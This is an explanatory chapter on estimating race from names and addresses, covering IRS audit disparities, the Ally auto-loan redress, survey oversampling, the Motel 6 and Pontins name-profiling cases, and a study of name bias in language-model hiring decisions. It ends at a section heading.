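*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits of those returns. The team, which included IRS and Treasury staff, used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each return's main filer was Black from their first name, surname and census block group (roughly 600 to 3,000 people). They had all three for 73% of returns and used whatever they had for the rest.

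They then estimated the gap in two ways. Weighting gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. A regression of audits on the race probabilities, which is equivalent to solving the equations in the grant example, gave a gap of 1.34 points. Black taxpayers were 2.9 times as likely as everyone else to be audited according to the first estimate, and 4.7 times as likely according to the second.

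Elzayn and colleagues prove how far each estimate is from the truth in a large file with calibrated probabilities:

- Weighted gap = true gap − (average covariance between race and audits among people with the same probability) ÷ (variance of race)
- Regression gap = true gap + (average covariance between probability and audits among people of the same race) ÷ (variance of the probability)

Solving the equations gave the right gap in the grant example because the second covariance is zero there. If both covariances are positive, weighting understates the gap and regression overstates it, so the true gap lies between the two estimates.

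There is reason to expect both to be positive for tax audits. The first is positive if, among people with the same probability of being Black, those who are Black are audited more often. This could happen because Black Americans are less likely to be married, which names and addresses only partly capture, and unmarried parents may be more likely to be audited over whether a child qualifies for a credit. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher probability of being Black are audited more often. Black Americans with more distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes, which can also raise the risk of an audit.

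Treasury staff checked this by matching taxpayers to North Carolina's voter file by name and address. They found a unique match for 47% of taxpayers, about 2.5 million people. Both covariances were positive. Voter files from six other states gave similar results, though those files were from 2023 and produced fewer matches.

Without these conditions, Elzayn and colleagues could not tell which group faced more audits, because the assumption-free method of Kallus, Mao and Zhou gave too wide a range of possible gaps. Their own range depends on the North Carolina pattern holding nationally. It changed little when they recalibrated the probabilities or used only addresses. They also found similar gaps for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

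### The credit behind most of the gap

Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers with low and moderate incomes. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. In 2014, the IRS audited 1.45% of returns that claimed the credit and 0.31% of other returns. The high rate dates to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement.

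These audits can be hard on families. The IRS conducts nearly all of them by mail, and in about two-thirds of cases it withholds the refund until the audit is over. Claimants who don't reply usually lose the money, even if they were entitled to it.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Between 70% and 73% of the gap came from the IRS auditing Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but received 43% of the audits, according to Fortune (2024). Other reasonable methods of calculation put the contribution of unequal audit rates among claimants anywhere from 32% to 83%.

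The difference was largest among unmarried men who claimed dependents. In that group, the audit rate was more than 4 percentage points higher for Black men than for other men.

### How race-blind software produced the gap

An automated system called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited. It didn't use race, so Elzayn and colleagues conclude that disparate treatment was unlikely. They looked for another cause in nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had chosen at random for detailed audits between 2010 and 2014. Because the choice was random, these audits also revealed errors on returns the software would not have flagged.

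They used the EITC returns in this set to simulate different ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants for audit. Some of the rules ranked returns by the amount of refundable credits overclaimed, and others by total underreported tax, which also includes tax on hidden income. Each approach had one version based on the true amounts, which the IRS could not know in advance, and one based on predictions:

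| Returns selected for audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Targeting overclaimed credits produced a gap close to the actual one, while targeting total underreporting reversed the gap. The rates in the table come from weighting, but regression gave the same pattern.

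The two approaches find different kinds of errors. Wrongly claiming a child can increase a person's credits only up to a fixed maximum, while a business owner can hide any amount of income. Among the returns with the largest true credit overclaims, 80% wrongly claimed a dependent, while 86% of those with the largest true underreporting understated business income. The filers in the second group often had real incomes too high for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black.

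An estimated 26.6% of Black claimants made mistakes about dependents, compared with 16.3% of other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that marriage rates are part of the reason. An unmarried partner who helps support a child often can't claim that child, because the rules require a recognised family relationship.

Poor predictions probably widened the gap as well. Choosing the largest true overclaims would have produced a gap of 1.1 points, and choosing the largest predicted overclaims would have produced one of 1.8. The actual selection produced a gap of 2.0 points. The IRS uses birth certificates to check who a child's parents are, and the father's details were missing much more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

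The alternative approach would cost more. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues found that the extra underreporting detected would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns, at least at first.

### How firm is the finding?

In a working paper cited by Elzayn and colleagues, Derby, Dowd and Mortenson found evidence of the same gap without relying on BIFSG. They studied residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments whose race was on record.

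The size of the audit gap is less certain. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025), in *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, compared BIFSG with recorded race for people in tax data. BIFSG overstated the chance that non-White people were White, and estimates based on it understated racial differences in the EITC. This result is about the credit rather than audits, so it doesn't show how far off the audit figures are, but it suggests that a study using BIFSG probabilities can miss part of a gap.

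People can also disagree about how much of the gap is unfair. Black claimants overclaimed refundable credits more often, so a rule that targets overclaims would select more of them even if its predictions were perfect. But they faced more audits than other claimants who had overclaimed similar amounts. Congress wrote the rules on claiming children, but it did not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of hidden income.

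### What the IRS did

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it "may" audit Black taxpayers at disproportionate rates. He wrote that the IRS had used race probabilities to analyse past audits, but had not used them to choose whom to audit and would not. In a September letter to Congress, Werfel (2023) said that internal work had validated the study's general findings. He promised far fewer mail audits of refundable credits and said the IRS had changed how its software used information about where children live.

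*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's tax watchdog, found that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal 2024, down from 183,607 the year before. If the IRS halves EITC audits but selects returns the same way, the percentage-point gap between the audit rates of Black and other claimants also halves, but the ratio between those rates stays the same. To reduce that ratio, the IRS has to change how it selects returns.

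The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned to test two others. One of those two is meant to detect false business expenses on returns that claim refundable credits, partly to test the study's argument for auditing more complex returns. TIGTA reported in May 2025 that the IRS had no results yet and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year and planned to use BIFSG, which had helped reveal the disparity.

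In 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to another possible source of bias. The IRS uses past audit results to plan new audits, and some claimants lose an audit only because they didn't reply. The IRS may therefore keep selecting the kinds of people who tend not to reply, whether or not their claims are wrong.

In a January 2026 letter, ten senators complained that the IRS had lost over a quarter of its staff, including 26% of the specialists who audit large businesses and wealthy people (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). According to the latest figures they had, the IRS audited 0.7% of EITC claimants but only 0.6% of people earning between $500,000 and $1 million. The senators also asked what the agency had done about racial disparities in 2025.

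The staff losses and a rise in improper payments could both push the IRS back towards cheap mail audits of credits. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reported that the improper share of refundable credit payments rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. In September, Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reported that middle-income earners were the least likely to be audited. We can't tell from these figures whether the racial gap has narrowed, because that requires a racial breakdown of audits under the new selection rules.

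### COVID-19 cases with no race recorded

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many case reports left out the patient's race. The federal government did not require laboratories to report it until August 2020. In Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, race was missing for 36% of the cases reported by mid-August (7,145 of 19,637).

Researchers used BISG to label every patient from their surname and block group, then checked the labels against the cases where race was known. The label was right for 93% of patients labelled Black, 84% of those labelled Hispanic and 69% of those labelled Asian, but only 55% of those labelled White. Using the uncorrected labels would have overcounted White cases and undercounted Black ones.

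To correct for this, they reassigned the labels of patients with no recorded race according to these error rates. For example, they moved about 45% of the patients labelled White to other groups. They repeated the process 100,000 times, choosing the patients at random each time, to see how much the results varied. The correction assumes that BISG's error rates are the same for patients whose race is missing as for those whose race is known, which may not be true if some clinics or neighbourhoods reported race less often.

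Including cases with no recorded race made the gap in infection rates between Black and White residents 1.3 times as large, and the gap between Hispanic and White residents 1.6 times as large. Most of this increase came from counting more cases. If the added cases had had the same racial mix as the others, every rate, and therefore every gap, would have been 1.57 times as large.

The Black–White gap grew by less than that because White patients were over-represented among the missing cases. The estimated infection rate rose 1.7-fold for White residents and 1.5-fold for Black residents, so the relative disparity was slightly smaller than in the incomplete records.

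The correction also lowered the estimated death rate among patients. All 456 people who died had a recorded race, but many survivors did not, so leaving out the incomplete records made the disease look deadlier than it was. For Black patients, the estimate fell from 4.6% to 3.1%.

Recording people's race when they are tested would be better than inferring it from their names, but it doesn't help with old records or forms that arrive late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* describes how delays in reporting race can distort estimates of health disparities. Health officials have to choose between quick figures that may be wrong and better ones that arrive later. They can use name-based estimates in the meantime and check them as patients' own answers come in.

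### Medicare's unreliable race records

Records of race in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, are often unreliable. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) explains that some came from questions with too few answer options, and others came partly or wholly from third parties. Where records rely on people reporting their own race, answers may be missing more often for some groups than for others.

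Medicare therefore uses a version of BISG that combines the race on file with the person's name and address. Suppose someone's name and address suggest an 80% chance of being Hispanic and a 20% chance of being White, but the file lists them as White. If the file lists 30% of Hispanic people and 98% of White people as White, the calculation is:

- Hispanic: 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.240
- White: 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196

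The person still has a 55% chance of being Hispanic. Ignoring the file would have left the chance at 80%, and assuming the file was correct would have reduced it to zero.

Medicare has used these probabilities to compare the quality of care that different groups receive in its private health plans, including whether patients get recommended screenings. The results help plans find where care is falling short, and no patient's treatment depends on their estimated race. But if errors in the records vary between plans, the comparison could partly reflect record-keeping rather than care.

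### Turnout and racially polarised voting

American voter files show who voted but usually not their race. Researchers can use BISG to estimate the racial make-up of the people who voted, then compare it with that of all eligible voters.

These estimates can make Black turnout look lower than it is. Argyle and Barber found that BISG is more likely to miss Black people who vote regularly, just as it misses those in prosperous areas. The people it labels Black therefore vote less often than Black voters as a whole. Analysts can test for this in Florida and North Carolina, but in most other states they have to assume the errors are similar.

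Studying which candidates each group supports is harder because the ballot is secret. Even an analyst who knew every voter's race would have only each candidate's vote total in each precinct, the small area served by one polling place. *Racially polarised* voting, in which groups consistently prefer different candidates, matters in lawsuits over whether electoral districts weaken minority voters' influence.

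The usual solution is *ecological inference*, which uses totals for areas to estimate how groups behaved. In its simplest form, it solves the same kind of equations as in the grant example, with precincts in place of surnames. BISG supplies the racial make-up of the people who voted, which is better than using census figures for all residents, many of whom may be children, noncitizens or people who stayed at home.

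The weak point is the assumption that each group votes the same way everywhere. White voters in mostly Black precincts may well be younger or more left-leaning than White voters elsewhere. McCartan and colleagues warn that ecological inference relies on strong, hard-to-check assumptions and can give misleading results. Party registration is easier to study because many voter files record it for each person.

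### Matching records by name

Many studies of group differences start by linking two databases, and the linking software can work better for some groups than for others. A person's name may be spelled differently in each database, so the software scores how similar two names are and treats pairs that score above a cut-off as possible matches.

A team led by Yashithi Dharmawimala of the Australian National University tested such scores on more than 300 million US voter records from 2016 and 2026. They found about 67,000 pairs of first names and 305,000 pairs of surnames in which the same person's name appeared in two forms. IJPDS, the journal that ran the study in November 2026, summarized it in *Does the ethnicity of your name affect how your records are matched*. According to the summary, the same scoring method gave different patterns of scores for names associated with different ethnic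 groups. Different methods could also give the same pair of names very different scores.

Name length could be one cause of this. If a typist gets one letter wrong, nine of the ten letters in Washington still match, but only one of the two in Ng does. With a cut-off of 80%, the software would link Washington's records and miss Ng's.

Overall accuracy can hide the problem, as it does with race labels. The summary gives a hypothetical example in which a system finds 95% of the matches for the largest group but only 65% for a minority, yet its overall score might still be close to 90%. In a study of a relief programme, minority recipients whose records the software failed to link could appear to have received no help.

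Linking errors can also affect tests of name-based inference. The tax audit researchers found a unique match in the North Carolina voter file for fewer than half of the state's taxpayers. They reweighted the matched sample to resemble the national population, but reweighting can't correct for every difference between matched and unmatched taxpayers.

### Checking the race that officials record

Surnames can also reveal errors in official race data. A police officer may write down a driver's race without asking, so the record shows perceived race at best. If a police force records most drivers named Garcia as White and not Hispanic, its figures are probably wrong, though nobody can tell from the surname alone which entries are mistaken.

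Such errors can shrink a measured gap, as wrong guesses do. Suppose officers stop equal numbers of Hispanic and White drivers, and search 6% of the Hispanic drivers and 3% of the White ones. If they record half of the searched Hispanic drivers and half of the unsearched ones as White, the recorded gap is two points instead of three.

Surnames work best for this with Hispanic drivers, and would be much less useful for finding Black drivers whom officers had recorded as White.

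## What happens when group estimates are used to pay, contact or select people?

Measuring a gap between groups doesn't require knowing any individual's race, but compensating the people who lost out does. American regulators faced this problem in December 2013, when the car lender Ally Financial agreed to pay $98 million over higher charges to minority borrowers. The regulators had used BISG to estimate the overcharge for each group, and then needed the names and addresses of the borrowers to compensate. Milder versions of the same problem arise in surveys, health plans and advertising systems.

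### How dealers marked up car loans

Many Americans who buy a car on credit arrange the loan through the dealer. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013) describes how this worked at Ally, which bought loans from over 12,000 dealers. The dealer sent the buyer's application to Ally, and Ally set a minimum interest rate, called the buy rate, based on credit risk. The dealer could then charge the buyer a higher rate, and Ally paid the dealer out of the extra interest. Ally capped this mark-up at 2.5 percentage points for most loans of up to five years, and at 2 points for longer loans and for borrowers with the weakest credit.

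On a five-year loan of $20,000 with a buy rate of 5%, a mark-up of one point costs the buyer about $550. Two buyers whom Ally considered equally risky could therefore pay different amounts.

The CFPB and the Justice Department examined more than 800,000 loans that Ally had bought between April 2011 and March 2012. The files did not record race, so the agencies put BISG probabilities directly into their statistical models of the mark-up, without labelling anyone. They then applied the results to loans made up to the end of 2013:

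| | Extra mark-up compared with similar White borrowers | Borrowers who paid more than the White average | Their average extra interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.29 points | about 100,000 | over $300 |
| Hispanic | 0.20 points | about 125,000 | over $200 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 0.22 points | about 10,000 | over $200 |

Ally put $80 million into a fund for borrowers and paid an $18 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. Fox Business' *Ally to Pay $98M in Lending Discrimination Settlement* reported that Ally said its own analysis showed no measurable discrimination by dealers.

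The agencies argued that Ally's policy of letting dealers set mark-ups had harmed minority borrowers and that no legitimate business need justified the policy. They did not have to prove that any dealer meant to discriminate. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2015) later attacked the CFPB for building cases against car lenders on disparate impact, which they called a controversial theory.

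### The regulator's test of its own method

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explained the bureau's method and tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from people who had stated their race. The bureau had already dropped 12% of the original sample, nearly all because the applicant's surname was not in the census table.

Adding up the probabilities gave an estimate that 7.5% of applicants were Black, when the real figure was 6.2%. The estimate for Hispanic applicants was closer, at 6.1% against 5.8%. The bureau thought this was probably because BISG uses figures for the whole population, while mortgage applicants are more often White. It defended using probabilities directly, arguing that cut-offs would undercount minority borrowers and could shrink the measured gaps. It also said that these statistics were only one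 factor in its reviews and that lenders were free to use other methods.

### The industry's objections

The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' trade group, commissioned a critique from two consultants, Baines and Courchane. In *Fair Lending* (2014), they ran a similar test on about 292,000 mortgage applications and found larger errors. BISG put the Black share at 11.0% when it was actually 7.8%, an overcount of 41%.

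They also compared mortgage interest rates. Black borrowers' rates were an estimated 0.14 percentage points higher than White borrowers' when the regression used borrowers' stated race, and 0.26 points higher when it used BISG probabilities. For Hispanic borrowers, the estimated gap rose from 0.19 to 0.30 points. If both kinds of error carried over to car loans, a regulator would overstate the total harm to Black borrowers about 2.6 times (1.41 × 1.87).

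As in the tax audit study, regression overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those given a higher probability of being Black have worse outcomes. Baines and Courchane found that the Black borrowers BISG missed tended to have higher incomes and credit scores. Such borrowers usually pay less for a mortgage, so the regression attributes part of the price of credit risk to race.

But the mortgage test is weaker evidence about Ally because it used the whole interest rate and didn't adjust for credit scores. The CFPB studied only the mark-up, which dealers added after Ally had priced the risk. BISG could still have overstated the gap if dealers in poorer areas charged everyone larger mark-ups, but mortgage data can't show by how much.

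Baines and Courchane also argued that combining loans from many dealers can produce a racial gap in average mark-ups that no single dealer creates. Suppose one dealer adds 2 points to every loan and another adds 1 point. If 80% of Black buyers and 40% of White buyers use the first dealer, Black buyers pay an average mark-up of 1.8 points and White buyers 1.4, even though each dealer charges all its customers the same mark-up.

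Baines and Courchane argued that a gap of this kind only looked like discrimination, and they wanted regulators to compare customers of the same dealer. They studied 8.2 million car loans and concluded that such factors, together with errors in BISG, largely explained the differences in mark-ups. But a regulator concerned with disparate impact could still object to a lender's policy that left Black customers paying more. In Ally's case, the CFPB had considered other explanations and decided that the company had not shown they reflected legitimate business needs.

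A later study by Lanning, which also used BISG, found racial disparities in loans arranged by dealers. AFSA replied in *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) that the result conflicted with the consultants' work and that BISG can be flawed.

### From an estimate to a list of names

Even with a perfect estimate of the total harm, the agencies would not have known whom to pay. In the CFPB's mortgage test, 160,733 applicants each had less than a 10% probability of being Black. Those probabilities added up to an estimated 1,859 Black applicants. The actual number was 1,466, but BISG could not identify which applicants they were.

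Suppose a regulator wanted to pay $300 to every Black applicant in that file. It could pay each applicant $300 multiplied by their probability of being Black, so someone with a 10% probability would get $30. The 160,733 people with the lowest probabilities would then receive an average of about $3.50 each, and roughly half of the money would go to people who were not Black.

The regulator could instead choose a cut-off and pay the full amount to everyone above it. The CFPB's figures show whom this would include and miss:

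| Minimum probability of being Black | People selected | Black applicants selected | Black applicants missed | Other people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29,702 | 10,405 | 1,466 | 19,297 |
| 50% | 9,714 | 7,094 | 4,777 | 2,620 |
| 80% | 5,210 | 4,630 | 7,241 | 580 |

An 80% cut-off would leave out 61% of the Black applicants. In Baines and Courchane's test, it left out 76%, and 22% of the people it selected were not Black. In neighbourhoods less than 10% Black, it left out 98% of Black applicants. It left out 41% of all Hispanic applicants and half of all Asian applicants.

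Sending people a letter asking them to confirm their race before paying them would prevent most of the wrong payments, if they answered honestly. But it would not help people below the cut-off, because they would not get the letter. The regulator could reach many of them by lowering the cut-off. At 10%, the letter would go to 88% of the Black applicants in the CFPB's file, along with about 19,000 other people who should decline the money.

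Ally's settlement left these choices to the CFPB and the Justice Department. The agencies would list the eligible loans, and Ally would supply the borrowers' names, addresses and Social Security numbers. An independent administrator would then confirm each borrower's identity and eligibility, using methods the agencies requested. The order set no cut-off and did not say whether borrowers had to state their race. It also barred everyone from requesting a review of who was on the list or how much they would get, so a Black borrower whom the agencies had left off could not appeal under the order.

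Critics worried more about payments to the wrong people. Craig (2016), in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race*, expected the bureau to contact many borrowers who did not belong to the minority groups it meant to compensate. In January 2016, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee accused the bureau of removing safeguards against fraud for political reasons, in a report titled *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II*. The committee had not adopted the report.

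Baines and Courchane recommended that every recipient certify or prove their membership of a minority group. They also wanted regulators to exclude anyone whose estimated probability of belonging to the group was below 50%. That minimum would have ruled out 40% of the Black applicants in the CFPB's test, even if all of them could prove they were Black.

Ally's fund was fixed at $80 million, however many borrowers qualified. Paying the wrong people could not cost Ally more, but it could leave less money for borrowers who had overpaid. Baines and Courchane thought lenders should get back any money left over from such funds. Under Ally's order, leftover money went to the CFPB, which could spend it on other remedies for the violations or send it to the Treasury.

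The CFPB had set out its general position on dealer mark-ups in a March 2013 bulletin. Congress voided that bulletin in 2018 under the Congressional Review Act, which allows it to cancel agency rules. The vote did not undo Ally's settlement or amend the law against credit discrimination. The CFPB kept its rules on disparate impact under that law unchanged until 2026.

### When lenders know how regulators will judge them

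Ally's order also required the company to repeat the BISG analysis every quarter. If the gap for a group reached an agreed target over a full year, Ally had to pay the affected borrowers. It could avoid most of these duties if it stopped letting dealers set the mark-up. A lender under such an order has reason to care about its customers' BISG probabilities as well as their actual race.

In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) built a mathematical model of a small-business lender that would approve fewer Black applicants if nobody regulated it. When the regulator relies on BISG, approving anyone with a high estimated probability of being Black improves the lender's measured record, even if that person is not Black. Approving a Black applicant with a low estimated probability improves it little.

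In a model with values set to match real loan applications, an unregulated lender approved 9.0% of non-Black applicants and 4.6% of Black applicants. When a regulator required equal approval rates as measured by BISG, the true rates became 8.2% and 7.2%. This closed about three-quarters of the gap, but the regulator would believe it had closed all of it. The gap remained because the lender still favoured non-Black applicants over Black applicants with the same BISG probability.

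To test the idea on real decisions, Greenwald and colleagues needed a better measure of race. They matched business owners to LinkedIn profiles, used software to classify the photographs, and checked the results by hand. This method measures perceived race, but it agreed with the race reported by borrowers in a pandemic loan programme much better than BISG did. However, they could classify the owners of only about 11,000 of the roughly 161,000 firms that had applied through Lendio, an online loan marketplace.

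The estimated gap in approval rates between non-Black and Black applicants was 1.3 percentage points using BISG and 2.3 using photographs. The errors were partly systematic. In the pandemic loan data, BISG was more likely to miss Black owners who had postgraduate degrees or lived in higher-income areas, and more likely to label non-Black owners Black if they lived in areas with a larger share of Black residents.

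This does not prove that lenders were gaming the measure, because in the model BISG understated the gap by about a fifth even without a regulation for the lender to respond to. Fisher and colleagues treat the Lendio result as an example of the bias that weighting causes. Baines and Courchane used regression instead of weighting, which helps explain why they found that BISG overstated a gap.

Greenwald and colleagues also estimated that if regulators judged lenders by borrowers' actual race, more loans would go to Black borrowers, but lending would also shift towards richer and better-educated areas. Using BISG encourages lending in poorer, mostly Black neighbourhoods, because it assigns applicants who live there a higher probability of being Black.

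### Finding enough people for a survey

Researchers can use guesses about race more safely in surveys, because they can ask the people they reach about their race. They often have trouble studying small groups. If a group makes up 4% of households, a random sample of 2,000 households includes only about 80 from that group, which may be too few to study separately. Researchers therefore *oversample* the group by inviting more of the households that seem likely to belong to it.

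NORC's *Big Data Classifier Boosts Representation of Key Groups in Colorado Survey* describes how the research organisation used a predictive tool for the 2023 Colorado Health Access Survey, aiming to get enough answers from each group to analyse its access to health care.

Suppose a state has 100,000 households, and 4,000 belong to the group. A tool flags 5,000 households, half of them correctly. If researchers survey 1,000 flagged households and 1,000 others, and everyone replies, they will reach about 516 households in the group, 500 of them flagged and 16 not. A random sample of 2,000 households would reach about 80.

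The researchers then correct for the uneven sampling by counting each surveyed household that was flagged as 5 households and each unflagged one as 95. The 516 members therefore represent about 4,020 households (2,500 flagged and 1,520 unflagged), which is close to the true total of 4,000. Wrong flags waste some interviews, but they don't bias the result, because the researchers use people's own answers to decide who belongs to the group.

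In this example, the 16 people from unflagged households represent more than a third of the group, so the survey has little information about members whom the tool fails to recognise. If the researchers skipped unflagged households to save money, the survey would have no information about those members.

### Health reminders and housing adverts

A health plan might use race estimates to find that Black members are missing blood pressure checks, and then want to use the same estimates to decide whom to call. An unnecessary call would do little harm. But if the plan called only members with a high estimated probability of being Black, it would tend to miss Black members in mostly White neighbourhoods.

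The plan could avoid this by calling everyone who was overdue for a check. It would then need the race estimates only to see whether the gap was closing. If it could not afford to call everyone, it could start with the clinics or areas where the most people were overdue.

Advertising software also selects who sees an advert, and users seldom know which ones they have missed. Meta, which owns Facebook, has used BISG to reduce racial differences in who sees housing adverts. Suppose that, by BISG estimates, 20% of the users who could see an advert for a flat are Black, but only 10% of those who have seen it are. Software can detect this gap from totals, without labelling any individual by race.

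To close the gap, the software has to show the advert to different people. If it chose them by their individual probabilities, it could repeat the problem in the lending model. The totals might look balanced because more people with high probabilities had seen the advert, even though Black users with low probabilities still had not.

### What a wrong guess costs

The harm from a wrong guess depends on what the person loses, whether they can correct it, whether anyone keeps the label, and whether the people it misses lose a benefit:

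| | Cost of a wrong guess | Can the person correct it? | Does anyone keep the label? | Do missed people lose a benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally's payments | Possibly hundreds of dollars | Not if the agencies left them off the list | Ally had to keep its redress records until the order ended | Yes |
| Oversampling for a survey | An extra invitation or a missed one | Yes, by answering the survey's question on race | Researchers need only the sampling rate | No |
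| Health reminders | Possibly a missed check | Only if the plan asks | The plan can delete it after the calls | Only if other members don't get the same help |
| Housing adverts | A missed advert | Rarely, because they don't know about it | Software that uses only totals doesn't need one | Possibly, if they never hear about a home |

Under Ally's order, the agencies and the administrator could use borrowers' names and Social Security numbers only to carry it out. But a borrower's presence on the list could still reveal that the agencies believed someone on the loan belonged to a minority group.

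The agencies could have invited claims from everyone with a marked-up loan instead of using BISG to choose recipients. The order covered about 2.1 million loans, so they would have had to send many more letters and face a greater risk of false claims. But Black borrowers in mostly White suburbs would have had the same chance to claim as anyone else.

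## How have guesses from names been used against individuals?

According to Washington state's attorney general, US immigration agents used motel guest lists to pick out people with Latino-sounding names. In Britain, a holiday company used a list of Irish surnames to turn customers away. In both cases, people made the guesses without software. Language models create a different risk, because a name can affect how a model screens a job application even when no one asks it to guess the applicant's race.

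### Guest lists at Motel 6

In 2018, Washington state sued the hotel chain Motel 6 for giving guest lists to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports people, without requiring a warrant. *Motel 6 provided guests' personal information to law enforcement without warrant*, from the Washington Attorney General's Office, describes the routine at a Motel 6 in South Everett. ICE agents came early in the morning or late at night, asked for the day's guest list, circled any Latino-sounding names and went back to their vehicles. At least once, they later returned and detained someone. The motel handed over guest information about 228 times in 225 days.

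The lists included room numbers, dates of birth and number plates, so an agent who had circled a name could also identify the guest's room and car. Motel 6 trained new staff to hand over the lists, although it promised in its privacy policy to safeguard guests' information. The company admitted that ICE had detained at least six people on or near its Washington properties.

The lawsuit first covered about 9,000 guests at four motels, but the count had reached about 80,000 by the time Motel 6 settled in April 2019. The attorney general said many guests had faced questioning, detention or deportation (Connecticut Public, 2019). Motel 6 agreed to pay $12 million and to stop sharing guest information without a warrant or subpoena, except when someone was in imminent danger. It did not admit wrongdoing (Morris, 2019, *Motel 6 Pays the Price for Allegedly Giving Guest Information to ICE*).

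Guests received more than $10.25 million of the money. The Washington Attorney General's Office paid people whose details Motel 6 had disclosed, even if ICE never contacted them, and offered more to some people ICE had questioned, arrested or deported. Guests qualified because of where and when they had stayed, so the state did not have to guess anyone's race, unlike the regulators who compensated Ally's borrowers.

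The agents' reasoning had two weak steps. A guest with a Spanish surname may not be Hispanic, and being Hispanic is very poor evidence about immigration status. Agents could correctly guess that a guest named Garcia is Hispanic and still end up questioning a US citizen.

### The Pontins surname list

Between 2013 and 2018, the British holiday park operator Pontins tried to keep out Irish Travellers, a traditionally nomadic ethnic group. On an intranet page titled "undesirable guests", it listed Irish surnames and told staff to block bookings from anyone with one of them. Staff also monitored calls and refused or cancelled bookings by people with Irish accents or surnames. These details come from *Pontins apologise for race discrimination, as equality watchdog announces action plan* (2024), published by the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator.

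The list had 40 surnames. The Irish Post's *Pontins apologises for anti-Irish discrimination* names Murphy, O'Brien, Doherty and Ward among them. Murphy and O'Brien are very common Irish surnames, and most people who have them are not Travellers. Staff also used accents and addresses to profile customers, according to a *Guest blog from the Traveller Movement* (2024), which the EHRC published. Like BISG, staff were combining a surname with a place, but by intuition and without any probabilities.

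Pontins also required all customers to be on the electoral roll. The regulator found that this rule was a disguised way of excluding Travellers.

The EHRC learned of the list and signed a binding one-year agreement with Pontins in February 2021. It later opened a formal investigation and announced in February 2024 that it had found 11 unlawful acts. Pontins apologised that September, saying it had been "clearly wrong" to refuse people because it suspected they were Irish Travellers. It agreed to train staff, protect whistleblowers and permanently drop the electoral roll rule. The Traveller Movement (2026) reported in *Reopened Investigation Reaffirms Unlawful Discrimination Against Romani Gypsies and Irish Travellers* that the EHRC had since reopened the investigation and confirmed its findings.

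### How a hiring model can react to a name

Pontins' list left written evidence of what the company was doing, but a language model might not. The associations it has learned between names and groups can influence its answer even if nobody asks about race and the file contains no racial label. The employer sees only "yes" or "no".

Researchers test for this by giving a model the same application under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used about 6,000 real job adverts and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model saw one profile at a time and decided whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The gap is the difference between the two groups' success rates over 24,024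 pairs:

| Model | Released | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the oldest of the 14 models and the only one that favoured White names. Seven others clearly favoured Black names, and four showed no clear preference. The remaining two leaned slightly towards Black names, but with so many models tested, those results could be due to chance.

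The average gap can hide how often a name affects an individual application. With Llama-3.1-8B, changing the name changed the decision in 3,643 pairs (15%). About 2,180 changes helped the candidate with the Black name and about 1,460 helped the one with the White name, so most of them cancel out in the average, leaving a gap of three points. Some of the changes may reflect random variation or a reaction to one name, but they would still matter to a real applicant. Even the most consistent of the newer models gave different answers in 547 pairs.

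### Company details can bring the bias back

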